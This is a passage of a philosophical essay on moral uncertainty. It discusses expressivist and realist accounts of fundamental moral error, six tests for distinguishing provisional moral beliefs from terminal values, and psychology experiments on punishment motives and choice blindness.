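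This lets Ruth doubt her ends as well as her means, since she can wonder whether the improved Ruth would value honesty for its own sake. It is harder to see how she could doubt her idea of what counts as an improvement. Ridge conceded that this idea is an attitude with no belief behind it, so she has nothing to be more or less confident of. He thought this was a minor problem, because ordinary people don't obviously have degrees of confidence about anything so abstract. Lenman thought Ruth could ask whether her improved self would still approve of the standards that define it. It might not, since people who become what they once admired are sometimes disappointed.

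Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected to both accounts. By then Ridge had tried to fill the gap by measuring a person's confidence in her most basic moral judgments by the strength of the relevant desire relative to her other motives. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge (2015) mentions their counterexample, in which someone falls in love. Suppose Ruth's desire to follow her ideal adviser has a strength of 6 and all her motives together have a strength of 10, which makes her confidence 0.6. Falling in love then adds 5 to the total, so her confidence drops to 6/15, or 0.4, although she has learned nothing about morality. Ignoring her other motives would avoid this, but then it is unclear what would count as certainty, because credence has a maximum of 1 and there seems to be no strongest possible desire. Ridge accepts that the example defeats his earlier proposal and is cautiously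 optimistic that his newer theory can do better.

Other expressivists have looked for a second dimension in the attitude itself. In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) argues that any expressivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge. The Frege–Geach problem is to explain what moral words mean in sentences that express no approval or disapproval, such as "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong". Mark Schroeder worked out one attempted solution, in which to think lying wrong is to favour blaming people who lie. Ruth's attitude can then vary both in how strongly she favours the blame and in how much blame she favours.

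*Attitudinal Ambivalence* proposes instead that moral uncertainty is really ambivalence. On this view, Ruth is unsure about kind lies when she has attitudes both for and against them. The account is simple and doesn't appeal to improved versions of ourselves. But it makes doubt hard to distinguish from conflict between values, and Dana, who is certain that both welfare and rights matter, seemed to be in a different state from someone who doubts whether rights matter at all.

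Smith was probably wrong that no expressivist can accommodate all three features. Several of these accounts explain confidence about whether honesty is an end well enough. They are worst at explaining doubt about the standards Ruth would use to correct everything else.

### Error as what improvement would remove

Simon Blackburn developed "quasi-realism", his version of expressivism, to show that expressivists are entitled to say almost everything that realists say about moral truth. Much of this is easy to show. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying, "it is true that lying is wrong" can express the same disapproval. Ruth can therefore say that people who approve of lying are mistaken. It is harder to explain her thought that she might be mistaken now, since she can't both disapprove of lying and reject her own disapproval.

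In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn begins his answer with qualities he admires, such as information, imagination, maturity and coherence. He sees that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. When Ruth thinks she might be wrong about lying, she is thinking that some improvement in these qualities would make her give up that judgment. Like the coherentist, she relies on her other views while she examines this one.

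One improvement is not enough, because the next might change her mind back. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, makes the idea precise with a few definitions:

- An outlook is accessible from Ruth's if she could reach it by a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards she holds when she makes it.
- Ruth's outlook is a stable point for a judgment if she makes the judgment, and so does every outlook accessible from hers. In symbols, x is a stable point for [p] if [p] ∈ x and, for every y, y > x implies [p] ∈ y. Here x and y are outlooks, [p] is the judgment that p, and y > x means that y is accessible from x.
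- Her outlook is an unstable point for the judgment if, however far she improves, some further improvement would change her mind again.

Ridge distinguishes between asking whether Ruth would approve of a change now, after the whole series of changes, or at the step "when she makes it". He chooses the last reading because it leaves a person no rational way to abandon a stable judgment. The altruist who reads the egoist novel approves of the result afterwards, which is a much weaker recommendation.

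Being stubborn does not make a judgment stable. Suppose Ruth refuses to hear any argument against honesty, although she admires people who listen to arguments and would change her mind if she listened to these. Her commitment to honesty is settled, but by her own standards it may well be mistaken. If she instead counts a change as an improvement only when it leaves her honest, no improvement could overturn her commitment, but it passes Blackburn's test only because her standard of improvement already requires honesty. A slaveholder could protect his views in the same way. The account is therefore most useful to someone whose standards are fairly general, like the qualities Blackburn lists.

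### Egan's argument

A judgment that really would survive every such improvement is a problem for Blackburn. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argued that quasi-realism allows other people to be fundamentally wrong about morality but does not allow me to be. With Ruth as the quasi-realist, the argument goes like this:

1. For Ruth to think she might be mistaken about honesty is for her to think that some improvement would make her give it up.
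2. Suppose her judgment about honesty is stable, so that nothing she would regard as an improvement would make her give it up.
3. She then can't think of it as both stable and mistaken, because that would mean that an improvement both would and would not make her give it up.
4. She can think this about somebody else. To call his judgment mistaken, she only has to disapprove of it by her own standards, and it may still be stable by his.
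5. So she has a guarantee, before looking at any evidence, against a kind of error to which everyone else is open. This is the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid.

In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) illustrates the fourth step with an imaginary Caligula who thinks it right to torture people. His views are perfectly coherent and would survive any change he would accept as an improvement. Ruth can easily say that he is wrong and will never find out. But she can't say that she might be in his position, never finding out the truth about kindness.

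The guarantee is even odder because everyone who accepts quasi-realism gets one. Ruth's friend could follow the same five steps and conclude that he is the person who can't be fundamentally wrong. Ridge says that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon both thought versions of this objection were especially damaging to expressivism.

### Whether the argument confuses two things

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. One is that a judgment is true if no actual improvement would overturn it. The other is that it is true if nothing Ruth would *recognise* as an improvement would overturn it. Blackburn accepted the first and rejected the second. Ruth can suspect that she is bad at recognising improvements, so she has no guarantee that her own judgments are true.

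The distinction is real, and Egan did conflate the two claims. But Sebastian Köhler replied in 2015 that Blackburn still had not explained what Ruth is thinking when she thinks she might be stably mistaken. On Blackburn's view, when she calls a change an improvement, she is expressing her approval of it. If she thinks that a real improvement would overturn her commitment to honesty, but that no change she would regard as an improvement would do so, she seems to have to both approve and not approve of the same change. Quasi-realists promise to explain such thoughts in terms of attitudes, so Blackburn can't simply rely on a realist's notion of improvement.

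Ridge tries to supply the explanation. He thinks Egan's argument confuses "would" with "could". I am confident that if I dropped my pen it would fall, but I can't rule out that I will drop it and a fairy will hold it up. The first thought is about what would happen in situations much like this one, and the second is about everything I have not excluded. Similarly, Ruth may believe that her honesty would survive all improvement, while admitting that some argument she can't now imagine could overturn it. In admitting this, she is thinking that she might be mistaken, which is consistent with believing that her honesty is stable.

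Egan could strengthen the argument by supposing that Ruth is certain that no possible improvement would change her mind. Ridge accepts that she could not then think herself mistaken, but he attributes this to her certainty, not to expressivism. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he gives some credence to the view that nothing is good at all, because intelligent colleagues have argued for it. Anyone who gave that view no credence would be smug, whatever their theory of ethics.

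This reply explains most of the moral doubt that people actually have. But it depends on expressivists being able to make sense of moral credences, as Ridge acknowledges, so Smith's challenge still needs an answer. Bex-Priestley also identifies a possibility that the reply leaves out. Ruth's value of honesty may be stable without her knowing it, and she can ask whether it would be true if it were stable.

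Suppose Ruth is 95% confident that no possible improvement would overturn her commitment to honesty. If she is a realist, she can split that 95% into 90% for "stable and right" and 5% for "stable and wrong". If she is an expressivist, she has to give all 95% to "stable and right". She can still have doubts, but only within the other 5%, where some improvement would correct her.

Ridge anticipated something close to this. He considered how Ruth should judge a future self who had become certain that no possible improvement would change her mind, and answered that Ruth would apply her present standards and find that self dogmatic. He is right about the future self, but Bex-Priestley asks about Ruth as she is now.

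### Accepting the result

Bex-Priestley concludes that an expressivist has to believe that if one of her own judgments is stable, it is true. He is an expressivist himself and thinks he can live with this. He describes three ways to do so:

- Everyone's improvements eventually lead to the same place, so nobody is stably wrong, not even Caligula.
- Caligula's stable judgments are true for him and Ruth's are true for her.
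- Caligula is wrong, and Ruth has a guarantee that he lacks.

Bex-Priestley takes the third way because he can't accept that Caligula speaks the truth. He argues that the guarantee is less arrogant than it sounds. In Egan's sense, being "fundamentally mistaken" means being wrong in a way that no correction one would accept could fix, not being wrong about something fundamental. Bex-Priestley thinks he may be wrong about any of his dearest moral views, and that many people are better than he is at moral inquiry. But he can't coherently think that he is wrong in a way that nothing could put right. He has never met anyone else he would call fundamentally mistaken either, though he has to look at the evidence before judging other people.

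He even counts this as an advantage, because it gives an expressivist an answer to a sceptic who says that Caligula is as likely to be right as we are. The expressivist believes that we have access to the moral truth because she has no coherent alternative. This may stop her from being a sceptic, but it shouldn't reassure her much, because if Caligula became an expressivist, he would have to believe the same about himself for the same reason. Each can point out what is wrong with the other's way of thinking, using standards that the other rejects.

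Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, thinks smugness is a fault in how people talk to each other when they disagree, and that the opposite fault is having no confidence in one's convictions. He proposes a rule of reciprocity. If Ruth and her friend argue about kind lies, she should not expect him to be more willing to change his mind than she is. She can follow this rule as an expressivist. Lenman also thinks that people's disagreements are seldom fundamental in Egan's sense, and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones are, so Ruth has good reason to keep talking.

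Lenman deals with the remaining cases by imagining the Others, clever creatures in a distant galaxy whose moral views strike us as strange and horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong. They are just very different, and we will never have to share a community with them. This is harder to accept about the imaginary Caligula, especially if he is our neighbour. Lenman would call it a political tragedy if we could find no terms on which to live with such a neighbour, and he doubts that a theory of moral facts would be much comfort. He may be right about that, but most people want to say that Caligula is mistaken as well as impossible to live with, and they think he would be mistaken wherever he lived.

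Gamester considers all these replies inadequate. He argues instead that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which of them is right. If Ruth would always put honesty first and her friend would always put kindness first, then neither is simply wrong, and Ruth has no advantage over him. This reply removes the smugness between people who respect each other, where it was most embarrassing. But it fits poorly with Ruth's own view while she is arguing, since she thinks that honesty does come first. It also depends heavily on who counts as reasonable, and Ruth and Caligula would presumably each exclude the other.

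### What realists can say, and what it costs them

Many realists can accept, as Egan wants everyone to, that their own fundamental values might be stable and mistaken. If the wrongness of lying doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, it doesn't depend on the attitudes Ruth would have after perfect reflection either. So she can think that her honesty might be stable and mistaken, just as she thinks Caligula's cruelty is. Some realists would reject this. Lenman mentions philosophers, perhaps including some Kantians, who think that every rational creature who knew the facts and followed the bare rules of rationality would reach the same moral view. If they are right, no one can make a stable mistake.

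Expressivists reply that allowing this possibility exposes a realist to scepticism. She says that Caligula's moral faculties are faulty, but when Bex-Priestley asks how she knows that the fault isn't in hers, she can only point out that he thinks torture is right. Sharon Street develops this worry with an argument about evolution, which Lenman summarises. Evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value. One possibility is that it tended to lead them towards moral truths that exist independently of them, which Street considers scientifically indefensible. If it did not, it would be a coincidence if our values matched those truths. Street thinks the argument also applies to quasi-realists who claim too much independence for moral truth. Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, replies that they should claim less.

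A realist can answer that nobody can prove their senses are reliable without using them, and that we trust them anyway. The comparison helps the realist a little, but we can explain why evolution would give animals roughly accurate eyesight, since animals that misjudged the edge of a cliff were more likely to die. It is harder to explain how recognizing that lies told out of kindness are wrong, if they are, would have helped our ancestors survive.

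The possibility is also hard to act on. If Ruth's honesty is stable and mistaken, thinking harder won't correct her, because no argument or experience she would accept as an improvement would make her give it up. She can only compare herself with other people. If careful thinkers who started with very different values also came to value honesty for its own sake, a realist could take their agreement as some evidence that they had discovered a moral truth. If they ended up with different values, she would have reason to raise her probability of "stable and wrong" above 5%, though she might still be unable to bring herself to tell the lie.

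## Tests for telling a provisional belief from a terminal value

Ruth may never find out whether her honesty is a stable mistake, but she can try to find out what kind of commitment it is. She can ask whether she values honesty for its own sake, and whether she would give it up if inquiry counted against it.

The simplest test is to keep asking someone why she holds a moral belief, as Hume did with the man who exercises, until she says that something just is good. But people also say this when they have forgotten their reasons or never knew them.

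Six tests can work better. In three of them, Ruth imagines a lie under different circumstances and checks whether she still objects to it, which helps to show why she values honesty. In the other three, she imagines changing her mind about honesty, which helps to show how open she is to doing so. A commitment can be terminal by the first three tests and provisional by the last three, so showing that Ruth values honesty for its own sake doesn't show that she would keep valuing it whatever the argument.

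### Means that become ends

Asking Ruth why she is honest is a less reliable test because people's ends can change, as John Stuart Mill pointed out in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Money is worth only what it buys, but many people come to want it for itself, and some want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill thought people likewise first value virtue because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and later value it for its own sake. He approved of this change because a lover of virtue does other people good, whereas a lover of money often harms them.

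Ruth may have told the truth as a child because her parents punished lies. Thirty years later, she may value honesty for its own sake, or she may still be avoiding a punishment she no longer faces. Either way, she feels uneasy when she starts to tell a lie, and she may say that lying is just wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar process in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves people from working out each case. For example, a society needs to deter crime, but few people can calculate which punishments would do it. Instead they feel angry at wrongdoers. They explain the anger by saying that an unavenged crime puts the world out of balance, and some end up believing that wrongdoers must suffer even if their suffering prevents no crime. Alexander offers similar conjectures about other values, suggesting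 that ideas of sexual purity began as protection against disease and that the love of nature began as a way of finding fertile land.

He also gives an example of how badly people can report their own reasons. He knows that he can't catch HIV by touching infected blood left on a chair, but he would still be reluctant to touch it. If he had to choose between eating some of the blood and inventing a plausible but false reason why the experts were wrong, he would invent the reason, but he prefers to admit that he is being silly. Someone less candid might invent the reason and believe it. Ruth could make the same mistake when she says that she objects to lies because they damage trust.

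To identify Ruth's terminal values, it is more useful to find out how her commitment would respond now if the facts or the arguments changed than to trace where her values came from. Alexander imagines an argument about such origins. Simplicio wants criminals to suffer even if it deters nobody, and Sophisticus tells him that this is only an obsolete rule of thumb misfiring. Simplicio answers that wanting to preserve Yellowstone is the same kind of misfire, since nobody needs to hunt elk there any more. Alexander adds that the wish to relieve suffering may have begun as a way of making useful friends. If such a history disqualified a value, hardly any would be left.

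### Changing the facts

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, the economist Amartya Sen (1967) called a person's value judgment "basic" if no conceivable change in her factual beliefs would make her revise it. Putnam (2002) quotes Sen's examples in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. In one, someone says that a rise in national income makes the economic situation better. His judgment is non-basic if he would not say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. In another, a person's judgment against killing is basic if no facts would make him think it justifiable to kill a human being.

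A non-basic judgment usually rests on another judgment. Someone may hold that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than the country's output, because he thinks this would cause inflation. If he gives up that theory, he may fall back on the judgment that governments should not cause inflation, and we can then ask which facts that judgment depends on.

The Ruth who cares only about trust clearly has a non-basic judgment. The Ruth who thinks lying is probably wrong in itself still objects when she supposes that the lie would make her friend happier for the rest of his life, so her judgment looks basic so far.

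Sen argued that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic". He considered two ways of establishing that a judgment is basic and found that neither works. We could ask the person whether she would keep the judgment whatever the facts were, but her answer can't be conclusive because nobody has thought about every conceivable set of facts. We could also ask her to imagine different facts, one case at a time. If she revises her judgment in any case, we know that it is non-basic, but even if she keeps it in a thousand cases, she might still revise it in the next.

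The cases that don't change Ruth's mind are still evidence that her judgment is basic. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is basic, and thinks that each case would have a 30% chance of changing her mind if it were not. After five independent cases that leave her judgment unchanged, her credence should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵), or about 0.86. In practice the cases will not be independent, because she will think of similar ones, and the case that would change her mind may never have occurred to her.

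Sen used the asymmetry against the economist Lionel Robbins. Robbins had written that a disagreement about ends is a matter of "thy blood or mine", and that if two people who understand the question disagree about whether charging interest is moral, "there is no room for argument". Sen asked how Robbins could know that both judgments were basic. One of the two may object to interest only because he thinks it ruins poor borrowers, and they could then argue about whether it does.

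According to Putnam, this also answers A. J. Ayer, who wrote as if all value judgments were basic and concluded that reasons could not really support them. Putnam adds that a more careful philosopher of Ayer's school could have accepted that much. He is impressed by the further point that nobody can verify that any given judgment is basic. He sensibly concludes that in an important disagreement about values, it is risky to assume that the facts are irrelevant. But a judgment could be basic even if nobody could prove it, so the argument does not show that there are no basic judgments, which John Dewey might have said.

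Even a negative result can mislead, because Ruth can value honesty for its own sake and still lie to a murderer who is looking for her friend. If she says she would tell that lie, she has not necessarily revised her judgment. Sen called a judgment compulsive if it settles what to do whatever else is at stake, and he distinguished such judgments from those that only give a reason. Ruth's judgment is not compulsive, but it may still be basic. To check, we can ask her whether anything is wrong with the lie, not just whether she would tell it.

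Putnam has a deeper worry about whether facts can be separated from values at all. Some words, such as "courageous" and "barbarous", both describe and evaluate, and he argues that no purely factual description can replace them. Suppose Ruth says that she would stop objecting to the lie if it did not betray her friend. She may be imagining a different fact, or she may have changed her mind about what counts as a betrayal. The test works best when we can describe the change without such words, as in "he will never find out".

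A similar difficulty arises when an experience changes someone's mind. Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, an account of Sen's work, gives the example of a white American who believes that privileging white people is a basic value of civilisation. He might change his mind if he had to live for a long time disguised as a black man. If he did, his value was probably less basic than he had sincerely believed. But it is hard to say how much he would have learned about other people's lives and how much the experience would simply have changed him.

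### Imagining honesty on its own

G. E. Moore's test removes all circumstances. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he proposed finding out what has intrinsic value by considering which things we would judge good "if they existed by themselves, in absolute isolation". We find out how good they are by comparing them in the same isolation. Moore thought that the most valuable things we know of are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, and that this was almost too obvious to state once people understood the question.

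Moore also used imaginary worlds to argue against hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes one of his comparisons, between a world that contains only pleasure and a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist has to say that the first is better, which Moore found absurd. A determined hedonist will accept that conclusion, and the test gives no way to settle the disagreement.

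Ruth can't consider honesty entirely on its own, because it requires someone to be honest with. She can get close by imagining a universe that contains only her, her friend and one short conversation, after which everything ends. She compares a version in which he hears the truth about his mother's death and is sad with one in which he hears a lie and is comforted. If she thinks the truthful version is better, the lie's later consequences can't be her reason, because there are none.

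Ruth may find it hard to believe in such a universe. *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* (2023) proposes a simpler version of the test, in which a person imagines a thing without any of its good consequences and judges whether it is still good. The paper argues that ordinary people have an "astonishingly difficult time" completing this version. Ruth plausibly would too, because in her experience lies tend to come out, and she can tell herself that this one won't and still feel that it might.

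Roderick Chisholm eventually replaced the lonely-universe test with a question about attitudes. He asked which attitude it would be fitting to have towards a state of affairs considered as such, without its circumstances or consequences. Ruth no longer has to imagine a separate universe, but she still has to keep the consequences out of her mind.

A bigger problem is that a person can value a thing for its own sake because of its connections to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and Christine Korsgaard's is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may treasure for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. Someone who applied the isolation test would imagine the pen alone in an empty universe, without the history that makes it valuable, and wrongly conclude that it had no value of its own. The pen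 is also a problem for Sen's test, because a collector would stop treasuring it if he learned that it was a replica, even though he never wanted it as a means to anything.

Honesty may be more like the pen than like pleasure. If Ruth values honesty for its own sake because her friendships are built on it, she may feel nothing about an honest remark between two strangers at the end of the world. Her indifference would not show that she values honesty only as a means.

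### Cutting the link to a further end

Ruth can imagine a case in which acting on her belief would not serve the end she suspects is behind it, while changing little else about the world. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant describes an island people who decide to disband and scatter across the world. He held that they should first execute the last murderer in their prison. They can't be doing this to keep order in their society, because it is about to dissolve. Anyone who agrees with Kant apparently thinks that the murderer should die for some other reason.

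If Ruth suspects that she cares only about trust, she can imagine that her friend will emigrate tomorrow and never speak to anyone she knows. If she suspects that she only wants to avoid feeling guilty, she can imagine taking a pill that will make her forget the lie. Reversing a consequence of the lie is more revealing than removing it. For example, she can imagine that the lie would make her friend and everyone around him trust each other more. If she cares only about trust, she should now want to tell the lie.

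Reversing the link can also show more exactly what Ruth's end is. Suppose five of her friends are about to tell kind lies, and she can stop them by telling one herself. If she wants there to be as few lies as possible, she should tell it. If she refuses, her end is probably to avoid deceiving people herself.

Most people have more than one reason for what they value, and a dilemma can help separate those reasons. If Ruth would give up £100 to avoid telling a lie that might be discovered, but only £60 to avoid one that certainly wouldn't be, the risk of discovery seems to account for about £40 of her objection. The other £60 may be for honesty itself, but it may also be for her friend's dignity or her picture of herself as an honest woman, and she would need a separate dilemma to test each of these. Nobody can be sure of having listed every possible reason, so this test has the same asymmetry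 as Sen's.

People also fail to imagine the dilemma exactly as stated. Someone who agrees with Kant may be thinking of the victim's family, whom the example doesn't mention.

### Effort spent on finding out

In the three remaining tests, we assume that Ruth knows all the relevant facts about the lie. Would she still try to find out whether lying is wrong? A person who regards a belief as her best answer so far has a reason to look for a better one, at least when the question matters and looking takes little effort. If Ruth would keep honesty as an end whatever the argument, she has nothing to find out except how to be honest.

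Ruth may read about honesty for other reasons, such as enjoying philosophy or wanting better arguments for a view she has no intention of changing. So we also need to know what she would do with the answer. Suppose she had an envelope containing the truth about whether kind lies are wrong, with a proof she could follow. She holds her view provisionally if she would open it and let a contrary answer change her mind, but not if she would open it out of curiosity and carry on as before.

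A refusal to inquire is harder to interpret, because people may refuse even when their belief is provisional. Someone who has read both sides for twenty years may not think another book is worth an evening, but would still listen to a really new argument. Other people are tired, or afraid of what they might find. An anti-realist may decline to open an envelope said to contain the moral truth because she thinks there is nothing in it, so the question for her has to be about what she would believe after further reflection.

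### Deferring to a better-informed self

Suppose a version of Ruth who has thought about honesty for much longer tells her that kind lies are fine. Would Ruth take that version's word for it?

The test depends on what the adviser knows. Railton's Lonnie should give up his glass of milk because the informed Lonnie knows that he is dehydrated, but his end, feeling better, is the same either way. Similarly, if Ruth defers to someone who knows that the lie will never come out, she is only being sensible about means. Testing whether she holds her end provisionally requires an adviser who knows no more than she does about this lie or its effects, and who differs from her only in having thought harder about whether lying matters.

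A person might defer to an adviser about honesty for either of two reasons. She may think the adviser is more likely to be right about honesty, in which case her belief is provisional. Or she may think the adviser knows her better than she knows herself, and can tell her that she never cared about honesty as much as she supposed. In the second case she is unsure what her ends are, but she may have no doubts about whether they are the right ones.

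If Ruth rejects an adviser's conclusion about honesty, she may just not trust the adviser. Carlsmith would not let a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain decide his values, though he was willing to hear its advice. To tell distrust from a settled commitment, we can let Ruth design the adviser. She might choose one who has had only one more year to think and has to explain each step. If she would reject the conclusion of every adviser she could design, however good the explanation, her commitment to honesty seems settled.

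Deferring is also harder than promising to defer. The mother in Frankfurt's example concluded after careful reflection that she should give up her child, in effect advising herself to do it, but found that she couldn't.

### Learning or loss

Ruth can also imagine herself ten years from now, telling kind lies without qualms, and ask whether her older self has learned or lost something.

Ruth needs to know how the change came about. If someone had drugged her tea, she would call the change a loss, but she would say the same if a drug had changed her views on chemistry, so this case can't show whether her moral view is a belief or a value. Suppose instead that the older Ruth was persuaded by arguments that the present Ruth would respect. If the present Ruth holds her view provisionally, she should be glad to have been corrected, as she would be to learn that a medicine she trusted doesn't work.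 If the view is a terminal value, she may admit that the arguments were good and still hope never to become the older Ruth.

It is important to ask her now, before her view changes, because afterwards she will probably call the change learning, whatever caused it. An altruist who became an egoist after reading a novel would probably also say he had learned something.

Grief makes the answer harder to read, because people can learn something and still mourn what they lost by learning it. When Ruth's brother Daniel stopped believing in God, he may have been sure that he had discovered the truth and still have missed his old life badly. Ruth might also regret hurting her friends for a rule she no longer believed in. It is more useful to ask whether the older Ruth, given what she knows, would want to undo the change. If Daniel would not take his faith back, his sadness doesn't make his faith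 a settled commitment.

### Ends that are still open to argument

The Ruth who thinks that lying is probably wrong in itself objects to the lie whatever facts she imagines. She prefers the tiny universe in which her friend hears the truth, and she would not lie to him even if it made everyone more trusting. As far as anyone can tell, honesty is one of her terminal values. Her commitment to it is also provisional, because she would open the envelope, she would listen to a version of herself who had thought about it for longer, and if she came to believe that kind lies don't wrong anyone, she would be glad to know.

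These results are consistent because the two groups of tests change different things. Ruth changes the situation but keeps her moral views when she imagines that her friend will never find out, and she changes her moral views about the same situation when she imagines a better argument about honesty. In Yudkowsky's model, a utility can stay the same however the probabilities change, and its owner might still be willing to reconsider it.

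Robbins assumed that people who disagree about an end hold basic judgments about it, and that nobody can argue about a basic judgment. Sen attacked the first assumption but accepted that no factual method could dispute a judgment that really was basic. People can also change their minds for reasons other than facts, however. Ruth might change her view of lying because it conflicts with her view of surprise parties, which she is surer of, even if neither view depends on a factual mistake.

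The opposite combination is also possible. If Ruth keeps a fixed rule against lying because it protects trust, she will not read the new book or reconsider when her friend is in tears, but she would see nothing wrong with a lie she was certain would do no harm.

Sen's asymmetry applies to openness as well as to purpose. If one good argument changes Ruth's mind about honesty, and she is not just worn out, then her commitment was provisional. But she can't prove that honesty is a terminal value for her, because a terminal value has to survive every change in the facts and every argument, and nobody can check them all. She can still have good evidence that it is one.

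| Test | Question for Ruth | What her answer can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen's test | Would she think lying wrong whatever the facts were? | One "no" shows that her judgment depends on facts. Many "yes" answers are evidence that it doesn't, but not proof. | She may say "no" because something else outweighs honesty. Some things valued for their own sake depend on facts, like Lincoln's pen. |
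| Moore's isolation test | Would an honest answer be good if nothing else existed? | A "yes" suggests that she values honesty for its own sake. | She may not manage to forget the consequences. A "no" may only mean that honesty matters to her as part of friendship. |
| Dilemmas | Would she still object if lying did no harm to trust, or increased it? | A "yes" shows that trust is not her only reason. | She may have another further end that nobody has thought of, or may not believe the story. |
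| Inquiry | Knowing the facts, would she make an effort to find out whether lying is wrong, and act on the answer? | A "yes" suggests that her view is provisional. | She may read only to defend her view, or refuse because she expects to learn nothing. |
| Deference | Would she follow a version of herself who had only thought harder about honesty? | A "yes" suggests that her view is provisional. | She may be unsure what she values and not whether it is right. A "no" may be distrust of the adviser. |
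| Loss | If good arguments ended her objection to lying, would she call it learning or loss? | "Learning" suggests a provisional view, and "loss" a settled one. | People grieve over beliefs they are glad to have corrected, and after a change they tend to approve of it. |

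## What experiments show about how firmly people hold moral commitments

All six tests depend on what Ruth says about herself, and she could be wrong about why she is honest or what would change her mind. Psychologists have compared people's stated reasons with their choices and asked people for exceptions to rules they had called absolute. In one experiment, they used a magic trick to reverse the moral opinions people had just written down.

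None of these researchers set out to separate provisional beliefs from terminal values, so it is easy to read too much into their results. Suppose Ruth says on Monday that kind lies are wrong, reads an essay on Tuesday, and says on Wednesday that they are fine. She may have corrected a belief, or she may have come to care less about honesty. She may also have kept the same beliefs and values but understood the question differently or been in a better mood. Her answers would be the same in all three cases. Researchers can measure how much answers drift on their own by questioning a second group who read nothing, but this doesn't tell them whether a real change was a corrected belief or a new value.

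### Whether people know their own reasons

Many people who support punishing criminals say they want to deter crime. Others, like Kant, say that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. *Why Do We Punish?* (Kevin Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) compared what people say about punishment with the sentences they give. Some features of an offence, such as how likely the offender was to get caught, matter for deterrence but not for what the offender deserves. In the first study, 336 people paid close attention to how serious the offence was and almost none to the chance of detection or to how common the offence was. In the last study, 351 people strongly favoured deterrence when asked, but their sentences seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved.

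These people may have been wrong about their own ends, but they may also have misjudged what deterrence requires. Suppose a thief expects to gain £1,000 and to get caught half the time. Only a fine of more than £2,000 will deter him. If he expects to get caught one time in ten, the fine must exceed £10,000. Someone could sincerely want to deter theft without ever having noticed that crimes need harsher penalties when they are harder to detect.

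An earlier pair of experiments avoids this problem. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) varied how serious the offences were and how likely the offender was to commit similar ones again. If the purpose of prison is to protect the public, people can see without arithmetic that a dangerous offender is a better candidate for it than a harmless one. But participants chose harsher sentences for more serious offences, regardless of how likely the offender was to reoffend. Carlsmith's *On Justifying Punishment* (2008) also found, in two studies with nationally representative samples, that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected what those laws led to.

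Carlsmith told *Science News*, in "Why people punish", that "people don't seem to know why they punish". This may be slightly too strong. Someone can want to deter crime and also think no one should suffer more than they deserve. She would support a deterrence law until she saw whom it would punish, and her stated reason would be real but incomplete. Still, if people who talk about deterrence can turn out to care so much about desert, Ruth may also care about something else when she says she objects to lies only because they damage trust.

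Ruth could also have made up her reason after she was asked for it. In experiments on "choice blindness", people fail to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose. In the first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

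Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. About half the people rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies. When people turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements came off and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

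Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals. This figure is cautious, because the researchers counted a reversal as detected even if a participant mentioned a suspicion only after hearing how the trick worked. Three independent raters also read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

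People with extreme views noticed more of the reversals, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9 they missed about a third. Those who said that their moral opinions were strong in general noticed no more than anyone else. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current controversies than on general principles.

These people may still have had real moral views. If Ruth saw her own mark next to a statement, she might reasonably assume she had meant it and try to remember why. For some statements, people also had to rank two things that most of us care about, such as the welfare of citizens and their personal integrity. Dana, who values both welfare and rights, could sincerely argue for either side. Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions would have lasted. Nobody had to defend killing innocent people for no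 reason, and probably few people would have done so without noticing.

But the experiment does show that people can give a fluent and coherent reason for a moral view they never held. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in many domains. So even a good explanation from Ruth of why lying is wrong is weak evidence about what made her think so. The tests in which she imagines different facts are more useful because they don't require her to explain her view.

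### A check on the isolation test

Imagined cases can mislead too. Moore asked people to judge things in complete isolation. A well-known similar test is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give a person any experiences she liked while her body floated in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that we care about living in the real world for its own sake, not just for how it feels.

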